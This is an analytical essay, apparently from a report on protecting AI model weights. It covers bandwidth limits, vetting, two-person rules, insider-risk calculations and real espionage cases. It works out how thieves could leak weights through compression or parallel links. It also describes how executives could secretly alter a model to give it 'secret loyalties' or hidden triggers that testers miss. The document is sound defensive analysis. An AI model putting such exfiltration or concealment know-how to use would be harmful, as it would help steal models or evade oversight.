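A 1-terabyte model has 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 megabit per second (10⁶ bits), copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality that a thief might well accept.

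| Outbound limit | Full 1-terabyte model | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 231 days |

A thief leaking data at 1 megabit per second could finish copying the compressed model if the leak went unnoticed for 34 days, the same length of time as the XZ backdoor. The bandwidth limit should therefore depend on the model's compressed size and a pessimistic estimate of detection time.

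Sending the weights in many small pieces makes the leak harder to notice but doesn't get around the limit, because every piece uses the same line. If a malicious program used only 1% of a 1-megabit-per-second line, monitoring might never detect it, but copying even the compressed model would take more than six years.

Leaking the weights over several connections at once is more effective, and the draft lets a lab have Weight Enclaves at different sites, each with its own connection. If ten sites held the same model and each leaked a different tenth at 1 megabit per second, the full model would leak in about nine days and the compressed one in just over two. The lab therefore needs to set the limit for all copies combined.

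The bandwidth limit can't stop a leak of the decryption key, because the key is so short. This matters because the draft requires labs to use encrypted drives for large transfers between sites, so encrypted copies of the weights will sometimes be outside the Weight Enclaves. The lab can reduce this risk by using a different key for each drive and destroying the key after delivery.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs a lab needs to send out, which is reasonable for a small research team. To make a thief spend a year copying the compressed terabyte, the lab would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 63 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that limit allows about 2,000 tokens a second, or 40 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each.

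The allowed bandwidth would be far too little for thousands of AI agents or a public chatbot. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, or sending only an experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out. A lab that needs much more bandwidth will still be tempted to raise the limit.

Whoever can raise the bandwidth limit has power comparable to a policy administrator's. A connection limited by its hardware is safer than a fast one limited by an adjustable setting, because raising the hardware limit would require someone to enter a Red Zone with a second person and replace equipment. The SL5 Task Force kept the hard limit in its June 2026 revision, but its *Open Questions* still lists the right figure as undecided because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

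### Whether a company can vet its own staff

The draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company can find an undisclosed criminal record or a false job history, but it usually can't find out whether a foreign intelligence service has contacted an applicant, which a government might know. Vetting also does little to predict how people will respond to later pressure. The assumed adversary has $1 billion, so it could offer ten custodians $20 million each and still have 80% of its budget. Some people who would refuse money might give in to threats against relatives.

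Revised guidance in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to screen staff. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear. The task force thinks this gives the strongest assurance, but it may require new legal authority. The second is the SenL system, which a lab can run alone, though it would work much better with information the government holds.

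In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting, but the memorandum doesn't require it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI labs have also been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spying. Former officials bring useful experience, but they don't keep their access to government files.

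*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This seems right for the few people who can release the keys to the most dangerous models, because no company can match a state's counterintelligence service and the public would share the harm from a theft.

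State law limits how much vetting a company can do in secret. Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) quotes a specialist in economic espionage who told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

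It suggests letting the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or having Congress override the state rules for a few defined jobs. Either would make vetting more effective, but an employee might lose their job because of a mistake in a file they could not see. A lab that used such recommendations should at least let a rejected employee appeal to someone cleared to read the file.

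Monitoring raises further legal problems that the draft does not resolve. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which secure doors often use. California gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds. It also generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a lab there could probably hold former custodians only to duties such as confidentiality.

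### What intrusive monitoring costs

Close monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and a monitoring system that flags 90% of spies and 1% of honest people. It would probably flag the spy along with about ten innocent colleagues. If the lab monitored only the 30 people with power over code and keys, the system would usually flag no innocent people. This is a good reason to reserve the most intensive monitoring for that group, provided the lab has kept the group small.

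False alarms might also discourage the reviewers dual authorization depends on. NIST's guidance lists disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as possible warning signs. A reviewer who keeps blocking risky changes could show both. If objecting to a release can lead to an investigation, reviewers may object less often. The insider threat team should therefore not hold a refusal to approve a change against the reviewer.

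Vetting may also make hiring harder. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures in Just Security. Checks on foreign contacts and travel would affect these researchers most, since many have family in other countries. Some might choose a less restrictive lab or go to China, which recruits them. The draft still leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices.

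US export rules for weapons-related information let companies check people for substantive contacts, such as regular travel to particular countries or continuing business ties with those countries' agents, instead of judging them by passport. This is fairer than excluding a nationality, and it also covers American citizens' ties if the lab asks everyone the same questions.

Excluding staff by nationality can also disrupt the approval process. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the rule on 30 June. If a similar rule suddenly excluded half of a lab's custodians and reviewers, the lab might have to stop releasing fixes or let fewer people approve them.

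Doing little also carries risks. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information in October 2026, after an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI. Dividing control of the release path and limiting bandwidth would restrict employees' actions without requiring the lab to investigate their private lives, so a lab can adopt both before it decides how far its vetting should go.

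## Whether isolation lowers total insider risk or concentrates it

Hardware isolation may let a company cut the number of people who can get at the weights to something like 20, and it can vet and supervise 20 people far more closely than 500. But those 20 control the code or the key, so each of them has more power than most of the people who lost access. Security specialists disagree about how much safer this makes the weights.

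### Fewer insiders or better-placed ones

The argument for isolation is that everyone with access is a possible insider. For this reason, some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people, but this is expert opinion, and only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed were insider threat specialists. Political scientist Scott Sagan reasoned similarly about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). More guards give better protection against outsiders, but each new guard could be an insider, and guards may become less careful when they think others are watching too.

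The opposing argument is that isolation gives the same power to people whose thefts look like routine engineering. Editing a key release rule is part of a policy administrator's job, so it stands out less than a server administrator copying a terabyte of weights. NVIDIA and ANSSI both warn that harmful code inside an enclave can still leak secrets, though neither concludes that isolation is useless. NVIDIA also assigns the auditing of key releases to the authority that sets the release policy, so a dishonest administrator there might control the record of the theft.

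Others think the benefit depends on who checks the company. Unmitigated Risk, a blog whose author has deployed enclaves, describes their value as a shift from "asserted trust to verifiable trust". An AI company that checks only itself still offers asserted trust, as AWS does when it vouches for the enclaves it runs. ANSSI wants cloud providers to let customers attest everything that runs when a confidential virtual machine starts, and to offer reproducible builds where customers can't supply their own software.

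Outside checks have their own problems. Unmitigated Risk cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders named attestation checking as their main difficulty with enclaves. It also notes that in 2022 some flawed machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how much the risk per person would have to rise to cancel the benefit of a smaller group.

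Suppose 500 employees can read the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning, which here means stealing the weights or letting someone else do so. If *n* people each have a chance *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 500 people, this is about 39%. If isolation leaves only 20 people able to release the weights, it falls to about 2%.

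Attackers may then focus their bribes, threats and hacking on those 20. If this raises each person's chance tenfold, to 1%, the total rises to about 18%. The company can respond by requiring two people to act together. The chance that at least two of the 20 turn in the same year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

| Who can release the weights | Yearly chance per person | Yearly chance of theft |
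|---|---|---|
| Any one of 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| Any one of 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Any one of 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Any two of 20 | 1% | 1.7% |

Without a two-person rule, isolation stops helping when each person's chance reaches about 2.5%, roughly 25 times the original figure. With the rule, that chance would have to rise about 67-fold. The 1.7% may be too high because it assumes that two dishonest people find each other. Approaching a colleague about a leak is risky, though an outside recruiter could introduce the two.

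### Whether attackers could raise the risk 25-fold

The most relevant evidence comes from spying on governments. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, covered 173 people from 1947 to 2007. Two-thirds of the spies since 1990 volunteered. An attacker who focuses on 20 people can put more effort into recruiting each one, but can't easily produce more volunteers. If volunteers make up two-thirds of the original 0.1%, recruiters would need to become about 28 times as successful to raise the total to 1%, and about 72 times as successful to reach the break-even point.

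This favours isolation, with some reservations. Herbig could count only the spies the authorities identified, and a professionally recruited spy may be harder to catch than a volunteer. More than a third of the spies since 1990 had no security clearance, so restricting official access did not remove the threat from people without clearance. Four-fifths received no money for spying, and divided loyalties had become a more common motive. Paying key policy administrators well may therefore help less than a company hopes.

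A small group is also easier to target if attackers can find out who belongs to it. A recent case at OpenAI suggests that an ordinary employee might be able to find this out. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that an engineer allegedly hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter, on about 28 September. OpenAI found the device about two days later, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

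According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), prosecutors say the employee used a productivity tool to locate executives and look up their meeting rooms and calendars. The recorder was a circuit board that sells for $13.99. If this account is true, an employee with no special access could find a company's executives and place a recorder near them for very little money. An attacker could look for key policy administrators in the same way.

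The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting conversations, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The motive is disputed. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege contact with the Saudi royal family and say a Saudi military official bought a plane ticket for the engineer's wife. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage.

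OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no indication that the employee accused of placing a recording device had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The case therefore can't show whether enclaves would stop weight theft, but it shows a limit of protecting only the weights, because putting every model in an enclave would not have protected the executives' conversations.

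### What Google missed for a year

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole secrets that his job allowed him to read. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. From May 2022 he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, he copied text into a note-taking program and uploaded it as PDFs, and Google's system for detecting data theft allegedly missed the uploads.

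The stolen files described Google's chips and the software that connects thousands of them to train and run AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, from January 2026, reports more than 2,000 stolen pages and doesn't mention weights. Isolating the weights would not have protected these documents. Because the files were small, taking them was more like stealing a decryption key than copying a terabyte of weights, and a limit on outbound data would probably have missed the theft too.

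The jury also convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, but in August the judge overturned those and upheld the seven counts of trade secret theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

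The judge found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to the Chinese government, only that he came to want to "make money off" it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A company that looks mainly for foreign agents could miss someone with his motives.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for about a year, which supports the worry about thefts that look like normal work. But Google had to monitor a huge workforce, and a security team watching 20 people might have asked why one of them was making so many PDFs. We can't tell from one case how much difference watching so few people would make, and thieves who were never caught may have behaved differently.

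Closer monitoring of departing staff would have come too late to stop Ding, who moved the files out of Google's network months before he resigned. He downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 48 thefts of intellectual property and found that many thieves took material shortly before they left. But a policy administrator could move a key out of the network on any working day, long before resigning.

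### When two approvals depend on one person

The 1.7% figure holds only if each person decides independently. It understates the risk if the same recruiter, grievance or manager can influence several people at once. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes two employees of one company accused of giving users' private information to the same government. A jury convicted one in 2022, while the other had left for Saudi Arabia. The case shows that a state may recruit more than one insider at a company, but it doesn't test a two-person rule, because neither employee needed the other's approval to get the data.

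Moore, Cappelli and colleagues also found thieves who recruited coworkers to help them. This can happen in small, trusted groups too. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan discuss the 1984 killing of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards.

One person may also be able to impersonate another. Suppose two of the 20 are login administrators who can reset a colleague's password and security key, so either can supply both approvals alone. With a 1% chance per person, the yearly chance of theft rises from 1.7% to about 3.3%. Someone who steals one of these administrators' accounts could do the same.

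Physical credentials don't always show who is using them. In December 2023, according to the indictment, Ding let another Google employee scan his badge at a building entrance so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China. Likewise, a key service that requires two security keys can't verify that two different people are holding them.

Overlapping roles can do even more damage. Suppose a theft needs one of five signers and one of five policy administrators, each with a 1% chance of turning. If the groups are separate, the yearly chance that both contain a dishonest person is

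(1 − 0.99⁵)² ≈ 0.24%

If one employee belongs to both groups, that employee can act alone, and the chance of theft rises to about 1.2%. The overlap reduces the number of people involved from ten to nine but makes theft almost five times as likely. Such an overlap could easily arise when someone covers for a colleague on holiday, so the key service should refuse two approvals from the same person, even if that person holds both roles.

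No key service can detect that two approvers answer to the same manager. Even honest approvers may both sign because they believe their manager's request is legitimate, and the log would then record the manager's single decision as two independent approvals.

### Researchers who still have plaintext

The calculation also assumes that everyone outside the group of 20 has lost access. Suppose 100 researchers still work with unencrypted weights, each with the original 0.1% chance of turning. They alone create a yearly risk of about 9.5%. Adding the 1.7% from the key holders brings the total to about 11%.

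That is much lower than 39%, but most of the remaining risk comes from researchers. A third approver for key releases would hardly change the total. Moving half the researchers to an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights would lower it to about 6.5%. A company in this position should fix research access first, even though each key holder has more power than any one researcher.

The expected harm also depends on how much damage each theft does. Without a two-person rule, isolation lowers the chance of theft in the example from 39% to 18%. It would still increase the expected harm if a theft by a key holder did more than 2.2 times as much damage as one by an ordinary employee. This is plausible for an administrator whose keys open every model the company owns, or who can delete the evidence. It is less plausible if only one model is at risk, because a stolen copy is equally useful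 whoever took it. A working two-person rule raises that threshold to about 23 times.

Isolation probably makes the risk of theft much lower if the company also restricts research access and keeps its approvers independent. If one person can still release the key, the improvement could be small, because attackers need only target a key holder who can open several models and make that person several times more likely to help them.

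### Leaders who control the approvers

Executives differ from other insiders because they can give orders to the people who are supposed to stop them. A chief executive has little reason to steal a model the company already owns, but might want to secretly use a version without safety restrictions, or have the model altered to serve the executive's own interests. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call the second possibility a "secret loyalty" in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power illegally. Their argument is about future systems and isn't based on a known case.

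Enclaves could make such a project easier to hide. When hundreds of employees can examine the weights, one of them may notice an unexplained new version and object. Suppose each honest employee who sees evidence of a secret project has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 20 such employees see it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If only two approvers know, the chance is about 10%. This is the same formula used earlier for thieves. Reducing the number of people who could steal the weights also reduces the number who could report a secret project.

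Attestation may not reveal an altered model, because it measures the program, and the weights are often loaded later as data. The company could then load different weights into the approved program without changing its measurement. To prevent this, the program can reject weights whose hash doesn't match one in its measured configuration. Outsiders would still need a way to learn how the weights changed when a new hash replaces an old one.

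Users sometimes notice an unauthorised change themselves. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users quickly noticed. xAI reported that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. The company then began publishing the prompt. A subtler change to the weights, or one in a model that only executives used, would be much harder for the public to find.

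| Outside party | What it might notice | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Unexplained use of many machines | What an enclave on those machines is doing |
| Log witness | A rewritten or conflicting history | Weights or releases that the company never logs |
| Outside key service | A request for a key under new conditions | Copies that someone made before encryption |
| Auditor who can test the model | Strange behaviour during tests | Behaviour that needs a secret trigger, or a model kept from the auditor |
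| Users | Strange answers from a public product | Models that only insiders use |

Of these parties, the outside key service has the most power to stop a secret project, because it can refuse a request instead of only reporting it. It also helps against ordinary thieves. Suppose it holds one part of the key, and ten of its employees each have a 0.5% chance per year of becoming willing to help steal the weights. If a theft requires one of them and one of the AI company's 20 key holders, who each have a 1% chance, the yearly risk is about 0.9%. That is lower than the risk with two approvers inside the company. The chief executive also can't promote or dismiss the outsiders.

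The company still pays the outside service, however, and could move its next model to a more compliant one. ANSSI's warning about "confidential" cloud services applies here too, since a customer can never properly attest a service that its provider fully controls. The outside service would be a stronger check on executives if its contract required it to tell the board and a regulator whenever the company tried to replace it, and if the company had to register each new model before training began. Without registration, executives could keep a new model out of the arrangement, and the outside service would never receive a key request to refuse.
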